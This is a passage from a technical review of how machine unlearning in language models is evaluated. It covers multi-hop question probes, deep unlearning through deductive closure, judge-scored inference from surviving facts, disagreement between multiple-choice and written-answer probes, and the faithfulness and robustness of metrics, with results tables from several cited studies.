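| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt to forget | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

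Accuracy rose with every added link for all 12 methods, although the original model was least accurate on the longest questions. Many of the individual rises are about as large as the sampling error for 100 questions, and the methods may all have been tested on the same questions, so their results may not be independent. But the averages rose in the same way for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, and on TOFU's invented authors.

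The framework is supposed to keep only questions that the original model answers correctly, so the original model's score of 84.1% on three-link questions is puzzling. That score may have been measured before the filtering. If it wasn't, the comparison understates the effect, because the unlearned models kept 20% of the original model's accuracy on one-link questions, 28% on two-link questions and 40% on three-link questions.

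Damage to neighbouring facts may also hide some of the knowledge that survives unlearning. A model can answer the question about Jack Torrance only if it still connects him with *The Shining*, and after unlearning the models correctly answered only 61.7% of questions about neighbouring facts. If every two-link chain with a damaged neighbour failed, the 27% accuracy across all two-link chains would mean about 44% on the intact ones. This estimate is rough because the two accuracies weren't measured on the same facts.

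The multi-hop questions changed the methods' scores more than their ranking. Ranking the methods by average accuracy over all three lengths agreed closely with RWKU's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.87). A tester who only wants to know which method is best may therefore get a similar answer from simpler questions.

One further test, on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, is harder to interpret. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on MUSE's questions about the forgotten books, but answered 20.5% of the two-link questions and 26.4% of the three-link ones. The gap could reflect hidden knowledge, but the two kinds of test may also have differed in more than the length of their questions. The same model scored zero on MUSE's own test of retained knowledge and 65.8% on Shah and colleagues' questions about neighbouring facts, which would be unlikely if only length differed.

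If the original model builds the graph, its output also determines where the forget set ends. Peleg and colleagues object that existing datasets don't mark this boundary in any detail, and their objection applies with some force to a graph that a model builds and labels itself. For example, Tabitha King's marriage to Stephen King is a fact about both of them, and she is a novelist too. If the marriage is labelled as part of the target, an unlearned model that retains it has under-forgotten, but if it is labelled as a neighbour, an unlearned model that has lost it has over-forgotten. The model's parameters can't determine which label a court or a customer would want.

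Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs outside sources or human judgement when the two sets overlap heavily. It also tests only knowledge that the original model reveals when asked. That works for King, but less well for obscure facts or the expert knowledge in WMDP, where models often reply inconsistently.

### Do chains take another route through the model?

To explain their results, Shah and colleagues suggest that direct questions and multi-hop questions rely on different parts of the model, which processes text in a series of 32 layers. They propose that unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, where the model determines the answer to a direct question, and leaves intact the later layers that complete the answer to a multi-hop question.

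Their evidence comes from Patchscopes, a technique for translating a model's internal activity into words. They ran "The author of The Shining is" through the original model and recorded its activity at each layer. They then inserted that activity into a second prompt, which repeats words in the pattern "cat is cat, table is table", and checked which word the model produced. They did the same with a sentence that describes the book by its protagonist.

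For the direct sentence, "Stephen King" emerged in the middle layers. For the chain, "The Shining" emerged in layers 1 to 11 and "Stephen King" in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the researchers could hardly recover "Stephen King" from the direct sentence at any layer, but in the chain "The Shining" still emerged first, followed by "Stephen King".

This doesn't establish that the later layers cause the model to keep answering the multi-hop question. Patchscopes shows that the name is readable from a layer, but the model may not use it to answer. The analysis rests on one example about King, chosen because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the multi-hop one, so some difference in activity between the two was to be expected. The range from layer 12 to layer 32 also includes most of the middle layers. Shah and colleagues call the analysis qualitative and the explanation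 a candidate, though their abstract states it more firmly.

A causal test would change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. A researcher could copy the later-layer activity from a chain the model still answers into the direct question it fails, and see whether it then gives King's name. They could also disrupt those layers during the chain and see whether the name disappears, while checking that the same disruption doesn't affect unrelated chains. Both tests would need many facts, including some for which the chain also failed.

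Two of the study's results fit the explanation poorly. First, the method that only prompts the model to forget changes no parameters, so it can't have damaged the middle layers as training might. Yet its accuracy also rose, from 14.7% on one-link questions to 28.5% on three-link questions. Second, asking the models to solve two-link questions step by step should turn the second step into the direct question that unlearning had disrupted, so accuracy should have fallen towards the one-link level of 20.1%. It barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%.

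A simpler explanation is that a chain leaves out the words that trigger the failure. The training data for unlearning may mention King and *The Shining* many times but never Jack Torrance, and an instruction to forget King may have less effect when the question doesn't name him or his book. When the researchers replaced the intermediate names in two-link questions with aliases, average accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 29.4%, which also fits this explanation. RMU's reaction to the word "Challenger" in SUITE seemed to be another example. The evidence doesn't rule out the explanation based on layers, and both could be partly right.

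### Six ways to combine facts

In an ordinary chain, each fact leads to the next, but there are other ways to combine facts. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test six of them. The example for Leibniz's law is invented, and the others follow samples from the study:

| Form | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism (an ordinary chain) | A → B and B → C, so A → C | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? |
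| Modus ponens (applying a rule) | A → B and A, so B | What is Harry Potter's job as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Leibniz's law (using another name) | x = y and A(x), so A(y) | Who is the wife of Richard Bachman, the name Stephen King used for some of his novels? |
| Conjunctive composition (finding what is shared) | x ∈ A and x ∈ B, so x ∈ A ∩ B | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? |
| Disjunctive syllogism (elimination) | A or B, and not A, so B | If the Minister for Magic isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? |
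| Modus tollens (reasoning backwards) | A → B and not B, so not A | Dumbledore's students all learn advanced magic, but Entity X won't. What follows? |

Qian and colleagues created 500 questions of each form from MQuAKE's facts, plus a smaller set about Harry Potter. GPT-4o wrote the questions without naming the bridge entity. A second model split each question back into single facts to check that they matched the originals, and another checked that the question had only one answer. The earlier study also draws on MQuAKE, so errors in MQuAKE's facts could affect both studies. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue that multi-hop editing research can only advance with reliable evaluations.

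They score each form by comparing the unlearned model with the original:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

If accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, forget quality is 0.75, or 75%. A negative value means that accuracy rose. TOFU's forget quality is a different measure, a p-value. The measure used here corrects for the original model's accuracy on each question form, but not for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on a form and the unlearned model guesses correctly a third of the time, forget quality can't get much above 45%, however much the model has forgotten.

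These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention shifting trains the model to pay less attention to the important words in forget-set text.

| Method | Single facts | Ordinary chain | Applying a rule | Another name | What is shared | Elimination | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
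| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

As expected, NPO scored lower on every multi-hop form than on single facts, but gradient ascent scored higher on four of the six forms than on single facts. Across the study's six methods and three models, ordinary chains had a higher forget quality than single facts in 8 of 18 cases. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady rise in surviving knowledge. The two studies differ in their questions as well as their methods, and many of the chains in the earlier study end with the forgotten person's name.

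RMU's results are the hardest to explain as forgetting. Its score of 22.0 on single facts means the model kept 78% of its accuracy on direct questions. It can't have lost most of those facts, so something else must explain its score of 81.3 on elimination questions. General damage to reasoning seems unlikely, since the model kept 99.2% of its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Elimination questions and questions about shared traits may name several people or things from the forget set, which could disrupt a model trained with RMU more than a single name does. A tester would need elimination questions about retained facts to check this, but the benchmark measures retained ability only with Big-Bench Hard.

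Attention shifting raised accuracy by 55% relative to the original model on questions that require applying a rule. The method taught the model no new facts, so accuracy on these questions must depend on something besides knowledge, such as the model's style of answering.

### When the question contains the answer

Some of these questions can be answered without a stored fact. The modus tollens example gives both the rule about Dumbledore's students and the information about Entity X, so anyone who can follow the logic will conclude that Entity X isn't one of them, even if they've never heard of Harry Potter. If many of the questions are like this, NPO's score of 26.8 is weak evidence of leaked knowledge, because a model that never learned the facts would do equally well. Gradient ascent's score of 88.6 would then be a sign of damaged reasoning rather than thorough forgetting.

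Elimination questions have the same flaw whenever they rule out all but one candidate and also name the one that is left. The question about Harry Potter's job gives away that he is a Seeker, so a model only needs to know what Seekers do. The question about Hedwig and Pigwidgeon does require knowledge of both, but it has several reasonable answers, such as that both are owls or that both carry post.

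These samples come from the Harry Potter set, and the questions written from MQuAKE may depend more on memory. Three people who checked 50 questions of each form rated them highly, but they were checking whether each question splits into the intended single facts. A question can pass that check even if it states those facts outright. A better check would replace the names with invented ones and ask the original model the questions. The tester should drop any that it still answers correctly, because they don't depend on its knowledge of the named people or things.

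Allowing several attempts can also make multi-hop questions seem to reveal more remaining knowledge than they do. For questions that an unlearned model had failed, Qian and colleagues sampled five answers instead of taking the most probable one, and counted a fact as recovered if any of the five was right. For Llama after NPO, this recovered 49.2% of the single facts and 59.1% of the multi-hop questions. Some of these answers probably were facts that the model still stored but had become less likely to produce. But multi-hop questions whose answers are continents or items from a short list are easier to guess in five tries, so the higher recovery rate isn't good evidence that chains preserve more knowledge.

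### Controls for multi-hop questions

A chain tests the forgotten link only if the model can recall every other link, both before and after unlearning. If unlearning the fact that Musk runs Tesla also damages the model's recall of his birthplace, the model will fail the question even if it still associates him with Tesla. The tester should therefore ask about each remaining link separately and exclude chains in which any of them fails. This keeps failures caused by over-forgetting out of the measure of forgetting, and the tester can report them separately.

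The known-fact filter should check that the original model can answer the complete chain as well as each link, because models often fail to combine facts that they know. Before any unlearning, Llama answered 82.9% of Qian and colleagues' single-fact questions but 65.8% of the multi-hop ones. That is close to the 69% expected if a model had to recall two facts independently (0.829²). The two larger models in the study fell further short of their expected scores, with Qwen3-14B at 60.6% against an expected 68% and Qwen3-32B at 64.3% against an expected 72%.

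The hardest condition to check is that the model has no shortcut from the first entity to the answer. If enough web pages mention Tesla and Pretoria together, a model can learn to associate the two without going through Musk. To check for this, a tester can change the relation. If the model also answers "Pretoria" when asked for the birthplace of Tesla's chief designer, it is probably relying on the association. This works less well when the answer is a continent or country, since the changed question may have the same right answer. For invented facts, a better control is a reference model trained on all the links except the forgotten one. It can answer the chains correctly only through shortcuts, guesses or clues in the wording.

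Finally, the test needs chains made entirely of retained facts, with the same length, logical form and kind of answer as the chains that include an unlearned fact. Choi and colleagues included retain-set chains of about the same average length (2.4 links versus 2.3), which let them distinguish the loss of a link from general damage. Shah and colleagues tested retention only with single facts, so their results can't show whether unlearning changed the models' ability to combine facts.

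With these controls in place, the most useful figure is how often the model still answers a chain correctly when it misses the forgotten link asked directly. Suppose 200 chains pass every check, and the unlearned model misses the forgotten link in 150 of them. If it still answers 45 of those 150 chains correctly (30%) while a reference model answers 18 (12%), about 27 of the correct answers are unlikely to come from guesses or shortcuts. In those chains, the model could still use links that the direct questions failed to detect. If both models answer 45, the chains add no evidence that the forgotten facts survived.

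## Should a fact count as forgotten if it can be deduced from facts that were kept?

A model can give the answer to a fact it no longer stores, if it can work the answer out from facts in the retain set. Suppose a model has learned three things about an invented family:

- Ann is Carl's grandmother.
- Ann is Ben's mother.
- Ben is Carl's father.

A developer unlearns the first fact and keeps the other two. A tester then asks for the name of Carl's grandmother on his father's side, and the model answers "Ann". The model could give this answer because the unlearning failed and it still stores the first fact, or because the unlearning worked and it combined the other two.

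Even if the model fails the question, the fact may still be easy to deduce from its other answers. Models often fail to combine facts they know, as the results on chain questions showed. But anyone can ask this model who Carl's father is, then who Ben's mother is, and make the deduction themselves.

A tester can use invented families to estimate how often a model deduces such answers. The tester teaches the model all three facts about half of the families, but only the two supporting facts about the other half. Suppose that, after unlearning, the model names the right grandmother for 60% of the second group, where it was never taught the answer. If it also scores 60% on the first group, deduction could account for all of its correct answers. A score of 85% there would be evidence that the model still stores some of the unlearned facts.

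### Blocking every route to the fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a standard under which the developer in this example has failed. They call it deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts a model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them, however many times one has to apply the rules. A method deeply unlearns the target fact *k* if

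*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

where *K* \ *U* means the facts in *K* that are not in *U*.

The rule for Ann's family is that the mother of someone's father is that person's grandmother. If the developer removes only the grandmother fact, it can still be deduced from the other two facts. Removing either of those as well blocks the deduction. The target plus either supporting fact is therefore a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that the target can't be deduced once the whole set is removed, but can be again if any one fact in the set is put back.

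Wu and colleagues score a method against *U*\*, the minimal set that it came closest to removing completely:

recall = |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|,

accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*\*|.

Recall is the share of that set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it left alone. Here is how the scores work out if the model also knows seven unrelated facts:

| What the method removed | Recall | Accuracy | Is the target still available? |
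|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 50% | 100% | Yes, by deduction |
| Only "Ann is Ben's mother" | 50% | 100% | Yes, it is still stored |
| The target and "Ann is Ben's mother" | 100% | 100% | No |
| All three family facts and one unrelated fact | 100% | 75% | No |

Unlearning succeeds only if recall is 100%. Every fact in a minimal set must be removed to block the deduction, so a method that removes nine out of ten facts from its closest set still leaves some way to deduce the target. Recall below 100% measures progress towards blocking the deduction, but a user who wants the fact may not notice any difference between 50% and 90%.

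Finding the closest minimal set can take an impractical amount of computing, so Wu and colleagues have a program generate several at random. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, it found between 6 and 17 sets. The program may miss the set that a method came closest to removing, in which case the reported recall is too low.

### What it cost to remove one family relationship

The dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 invented people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs). It also has 48 rules for deducing relationships. For example, if Camila Flores's husband is Wyatt Ross's father, then Wyatt is her child.

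The researchers taught the facts to four models. They then unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time, at many different strengths. Besides gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, they tested a method called Who's Harry Potter, which lowers the probability of words that extra training on the target fact makes more likely. These are the accuracies once recall had reached at least 80%:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
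|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

No method reached 80% on both scores. Even with the best result, 77%, removing most of one minimal set also removed roughly 160 of the model's other 690 or so facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other loss, but preventing its deduction can require removing more than ten facts.

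The methods trained only on the target fact, so the experiment tested whether forgetting spreads to the supporting facts by itself. It did, but not very selectively. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall on the two Llama models, they kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the other family relationships. A method that removes 40% of all family relationships will remove many supporting facts by chance, and recall is then scored on whichever minimal set it happened to remove most completely. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models did better because larger models capture better how facts are connected. The scores don't show whether the models forgot facts because they were connected to the target or just because the sentences were similar.

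A developer who knows the rules can put a whole minimal set into the training data instead of relying on forgetting to spread. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method of this kind. The method searches a model's answers and internal activity for facts that lead to the target, then computes a minimum cut to choose which ones to unlearn. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path between two points in a network. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than from unlearning the target alone, with the model's usefulness preserved.

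The rules are also a weak point. The one about Camila Flores is wrong for any stepmother, and two of the rules printed for the relation "child" make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law a child, though this may be a misprint. A model can also guess some answers, and so appear to retain facts it has lost, because test questions such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" have only 11 possible relationships as answers and the names give hints.

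### When the kept facts are only evidence

Most real facts don't follow from others with certainty. If a model has forgotten who runs a company but still knows that a certain person oversees its operations and signs its executive decisions, that person is probably the chief executive. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replace the fixed rules with a judgement of how strongly the surviving facts support the target. (Two of them also worked on deep unlearning, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

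They took their facts from YAGO3-10, a public database with over a million triples, and chose 200 targets that each model already knew. For each target, a program looks for chains of up to three facts that link its subject to its object. It takes candidate facts from the database and asks the unlearned model about each one, with the options Yes, No and Unknown. The program adds a fact to the supporting subgraph, the network of facts from which the target might be deduced, if the model picks Yes and the entropy of its three probabilities is at most 1 bit (the same measure as for option letters, but with base-2 logarithms).

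If the model gives Yes 80% and the other options 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 and the program includes the fact. Oddly, the cutoff also lets in a fact when the model gives Yes 51% and No 49%, since the entropy is just under 1. If the model gives Yes 70% and the other options 15% each, the entropy is 1.18 and the program leaves the fact out.

A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then receives the subgraph and the model's confidence in each fact. Its instructions are to ignore anything else it knows and to rate from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows. With *f* for the rating, the score for one target is

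(*f* before unlearning − *f* after) / *f* before.

A drop from 5 to 4 scores 0.2, and 1 means that the judge can no longer infer the target at all. For comparison, the researchers computed the same score with the judge seeing only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. They ran 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up, including these:

| Model and method | Score, target alone | Score, with supporting facts | Supporting facts that survived | Answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same |
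|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 6% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.32 | 66% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.29 | 63% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent on all parameters | 0.80 | 0.62 | 27% | 26% |

(Wei and colleagues call the fourth column "recall" too, but it counts the supporting facts that survived. A low value is therefore good here, whereas in the deep unlearning study a high one is.)

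Including the supporting facts lowered the score in all 40 cases, so testing the target alone overstates forgetting by this measure. The median drop, however, was only about 0.08 on a scale that ends at 1. Wei and colleagues report that most scores fell by at least 20% and over half of them by more than 30%, but some of these percentages are relative to very low scores. When they trained Llama on random labels, for example, the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. In many of the 40 cases, the larger problem was that the method had hardly removed the target.

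In one example, a model was no longer confident after unlearning that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. But it retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the target from these two facts, though the inference is loose, because a property company owns many buildings and an architect known for working with it need not have designed this one.

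The judge also knows which conclusion to look for. A stranger with only the subgraph could draw many conclusions, most of which might be false. Wei and colleagues inspected the judge's reasoning on 50 targets and found that it never used outside knowledge, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. Those checks show that the judge follows its instructions and rates much as people do when given the same target. To find out whether someone could identify the fact from the subgraph alone, a tester could mix in false targets of the same kind, such as another building the company owns. If the judge rates those just as highly, the subgraph reveals little about which target is true.

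The score also depends on the entropy cutoff. When the researchers required higher model confidence for a supporting fact to count, fewer facts qualified and unlearning looked more effective. So it makes sense to report the score at several cutoffs.

### Facts that follow from the target

Deep unlearning covers facts from which the target can be deduced. FaithUn, a 2025 benchmark of questions about real-world facts, also covers facts that follow from the target. Qian and colleagues say faithful unlearning should remove a fact and its connected variants but leave unrelated facts intact. In their example, a model can't state Tom Cruise's nationality after unlearning but can still name the continent his country is in.

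If a model no longer gives Cruise's nationality but still answers that his country is in North America, it may have succeeded by the standard of deep unlearning, because the continent narrows down his nationality but isn't enough to deduce it. By FaithUn's standard it seems to have failed, because the continent question depends on the nationality and the model should have lost both answers. The opposite can also happen. A model might fail every variant of the question about Carl's grandmother but still name his father and his father's mother when asked about them separately, and those two facts are enough to deduce who she is.

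### The same question under two goals

Whether unlearning should also remove a fact that can be deduced from kept facts depends on which of the goals from the first section the developer has. If the goal is to stop anyone from getting a fact out of the model, it hardly matters whether the model stores the fact or deduces it. A patient who wants her diagnosis removed gains little if the model still reveals that she takes a drug prescribed almost only for that disease. Likewise, someone trying to build a weapon can use a dangerous procedure whether the model recalls it whole or works it out from its parts.

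If the aim is to match a model that never saw the data, the unlearned model should still be allowed to deduce the fact. A reference model trained on everything except the sentence "Ann is Carl's grandmother" would still learn about Ann and Ben, and could still name Carl's grandmother. An unlearned model that can't do so has forgotten too much, as it would have if it had lost a fact that also appears in the retain texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers define unlearning this way to meet data regulations. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) similarly links the original motivation of Europe's data protection law to removing the influence of specific records, which is a different aim from making a fact impossible to extract.

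Critics of the stricter standard can also raise practical objections. The supporting facts may matter to other people. Ben never asked the model to forget his mother, and the definition doesn't specify whether to remove the fact about her or the one about his son. If both facts are in a public register, removing one from the model also protects very little. And once weak evidence counts, almost any fact about a person supports some other fact about them, so it's hard to decide where removal should stop. The definition that Wei and colleagues use partly answers this last objection by requiring only that the judge's rating not exceed a tolerance γ. But someone still has to choose γ, and a sensible value for a diagnosis would be far too strict for the name of an office building's designer.

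Choi and colleagues left open how many hops unlearning should reach, and a tester can't leave it open, because the answer key depends on it:

| Question | Goal: match a model that never saw the sentence | Goal: make the fact unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Carl's grandmother on his father's side? | Forget, but only down to the reference model's score | Forget |
| Who is the mother of Carl's father? | Retain | Forget |
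| Who is Ben's mother? | Retain | Forget this or the next one |
| Who is Carl's father? | Retain | Forget this or the previous one |
| Where was Ben born? | Retain | Retain |

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions like the second one, each about a different family. The reference model answers 60 correctly, one unlearned model answers 58 and another answers 5. Under the first goal, the model that scores 58 is almost perfect, and the model that scores 5 has lost an ability it should have kept. Under the second goal, the model that scores 58 has forgotten too little. The model that scores 5 looks much better, but the tester also has to ask about the two supporting facts separately, since a user could combine them.

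The two goals conflict less when a request covers a person instead of a sentence. If Ann asks a developer to remove everything about her, "Ann is Ben's mother" also goes into the forget set. A reference model trained without data about Ann could not deduce her name, so under either goal the unlearned model should no longer be able to name Carl's grandmother. It should still know that Ben is Carl's father.

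## When the probes disagree, how can one tell which to trust?

Two probes can give opposite results for the same unlearned model. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity texts as the forget set, and tested the results on WMDP in two formats. In one, the model picked an option, and in the other, it wrote an answer and a second model checked whether the correct answer followed logically from what it wrote.

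Five of the methods push the model's output away from the original model's: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two NPO variants meant to resist later retraining. RMU and three related methods disturb its internal activity. The other three train it to decline. DPO teaches it to prefer a refusal to the true answer, IDK+AP trains it on refusals more directly, and ELM steers it towards answering like someone who knows little about the subject. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's written answer entailed the correct answer.

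| Method | Approach | Right written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 70% |
| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Push output away | 0% |
| NPO | Push output away | 2% |
| Gradient difference | Push output away | 3% |
| TAR | Disturb internal activity | 0% |
| RMU | Disturb internal activity | 16% |
| RR | Disturb internal activity | 18% |
| RMU+LAT | Disturb internal activity | 21% |
| IDK+AP | Train refusals | 7% |
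| DPO | Train refusals | 24% |
| ELM | Train refusals | 38% |

Two other judges, a larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini, put the methods in the same order apart from one tie.

Multiple-choice questions can rank the methods differently from written answers. NPO and RMU left similar multiple-choice accuracies (28% and 27%), but the model unlearned with RMU gave eight times as many right written answers. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO left more knowledge than RMU by multiple choice (36% against 32%) but less by written answers (28% against 34%). The refusal methods did worse than the others on multiple-choice questions, which offer no way to decline, yet one of them, IDK+AP, beat RMU on written answers.

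Fan and colleagues also ranked the 12 methods by their average place on four measures: forgetting and retained ability, each in both formats. RMU had the best average rank, although it placed only eighth on forgetting in the written format. IDK+AP, which placed seventh on that measure, came last overall.

### Picking an option and writing nonsense

One WMDP question is about a risk of obtaining virus particles. The original model correctly chose B, and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". The multiple-choice results alone would have looked like two ordinary wrong answers.

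In the NPO model, all four letters had similarly low scores, and the tokens that make up the gibberish scored much higher. The RMU model's scores stayed closer to the original's, but the letters ranked in a different order.

Because the NPO model writes gibberish, its 2% on written answers is weak evidence of thorough forgetting. The Qwen model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after NPO, but 90% after RMU. Its MMLU scores were 72% after NPO and 76% after RMU, so this multiple-choice test of retained knowledge would have missed most of the damage. The pattern is less clear for Llama, where the MMLU gap was wider, with 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU.

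RMU's 16% is also hard to interpret. In the printed example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the prompt for written answers still listed the options. If it did, a model that copied an option at random would be right 25% of the time, so 16% would not be evidence that the knowledge survived.

### Trying a metric on models whose history is known

Nobody knows what these unlearned models still know, so their scores alone can't show which format is more accurate. A tester can first try a metric on models whose training they control. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues developed this approach for text models, working mainly with TOFU. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Open-MMUnlearning* to models that take images as well as text.

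They first trained one pool of models on the target facts and another pool without them. A metric is faithful if its scores separate the two pools:

faithfulness = Pr(*m*(*A*) > *m*(*B*)),

where *m* is the metric, turned so that a higher value means more knowledge, *A* is a random model from the pool with the facts and *B* a random model from the pool without them. (Ties count as half.) This is the AUROC from Kaleem's experiment, where 0.5 means no separation.

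Each pool had 15 models, trained on three datasets at five learning rates each. The models with the facts learned them in the original wording, in paraphrases or in longer answers. The models without them were trained on the retained facts alone, with false answers to the target questions, or with unrelated biographies. Training on false answers makes a model familiar with the questions without teaching it the facts, so a metric that responds only to familiar wording should wrongly score that model as knowing them.

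Faithfulness doesn't test whether a metric can detect suppressed knowledge, because no model in either pool has undergone unlearning. A metric could perfectly separate models that were taught a fact from those that weren't, and still fail to detect the fact in a model trained to suppress it.

### Does the verdict survive a change to the model?

To catch hidden facts, both frameworks change the unlearned model and measure it again. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, adds no information about the forgotten facts. If they reappear afterwards, the first verdict was wrong. With *u* as a score that is higher when the model seems to have forgotten more,

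quantization robustness = min(*u* after / *u* before, 1).

In Fan and colleagues' tests on MUSE's Harry Potter books, a model unlearned with NPO had a text-overlap score of 2.1 out of 100 on forget-set questions. After they quantized its parameters to four bits each, the score rose to 30.3. *u* therefore fell from 0.979 to 0.697, giving a robustness of 0.71. On WMDP, quantization left the NPO model's multiple-choice accuracy at 28%.

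A lower score after quantization can mislead too. RMU's overlap score on the same books fell from 24.4 to 8.2, which looks like better forgetting, but its score on retained questions also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8.

Relearning is different, because it does supply the facts. Any model will learn them if trained on them, so the tester gives the same training to a reference model and compares how far each score drops:

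relearning robustness = min(drop in the reference model's *u* / drop in the unlearned model's *u*, 1).

If the reference model drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and the unlearned model from 0.90 to 0.40, the result is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the reference model learned them for the first time, so it probably still had some trace of them when it was counted as unlearned by the metric. Models were left out if they had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness or hadn't forgotten enough by the metric in question.

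Chen and colleagues combined the two robustness scores by their harmonic mean, and combined the result with faithfulness in the same way. They tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (overlap of short word sequences) | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.921 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| Truth ratio | 0.896 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
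| Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a reference model | 0.888 | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from a reference model | 0.793 | 0.934 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.766 | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| Multiple choice | 0.740 | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 |

The other five metrics estimate whether a text was in the training data, and their overall scores ran from 0.493 to 0.873.

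High robustness means little without faithfulness, because a metric that misses a fact both before and after quantization still counts as perfectly stable. Scores on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions hardly changed when the models did, but they also hardly distinguished models that had the facts from models that didn't.

### Which of these results apply to text models?

The procedure applies directly, since it came from work on text. The ranking is less certain to transfer, because it comes from one model and one benchmark, and a model can fail a question about a photograph because it doesn't recognise the person. With 15 models per pool, the standard error is roughly 0.06 for a faithfulness score near 0.9 and 0.10 for one near 0.6, so the data don't firmly place BLEU above ROUGE-L.

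Multiple choice's poor result is probably due more to these models than to the format. In Chen and colleagues' separate comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, a model trained on the facts picked the right option for 38.8% of forget-set questions, and one not trained on them did so for 36.7%. The training had barely taught the first model to answer such questions, so a multiple-choice score could not show whether the facts had been unlearned. By contrast, one of Deeb and Roger's models reached 98% after learning their text-only birthdays, far above a model that never learned them.

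The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison had a built-in advantage in reaching 0.991. It measures a model's distance from a reference model trained only on the retained facts, and a third of the models in the pool without the facts were trained on that same data. The figure doesn't help a tester working with real facts, who has no reference model.

Chen and colleagues rank unlearning methods by a composite forgetting score that averages several metrics. The score was 0.687 for the model with the facts and 0.696 for the model that never learned them, so it barely separated the two cases that matter most. Gradient ascent scored much higher, at 0.774, even though it had wrecked the model. The same problem could arise with text models, so anyone who builds a composite score for them should first test it on such a pair, one model with the facts and one without.

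### Three criteria for a metric

Miao and colleagues judge metrics by practicality, exactness and robustness. A metric is practical if it needs no reference model. Exactness has two halves:

positive exactness = 1 − |score of the reference model − best possible score| / range,

negative exactness = 1 − |score of the model with all the facts − worst possible score| / range.

Robustness here means that the score stays the same after training unrelated to the forget set, such as learning new data or unlearning something else. These are results for Llama-2-7B on a modified version of TOFU:

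| Metric | Practical? | Positive exactness | Negative exactness | Robustness to unlearning other data | Robustness to learning new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
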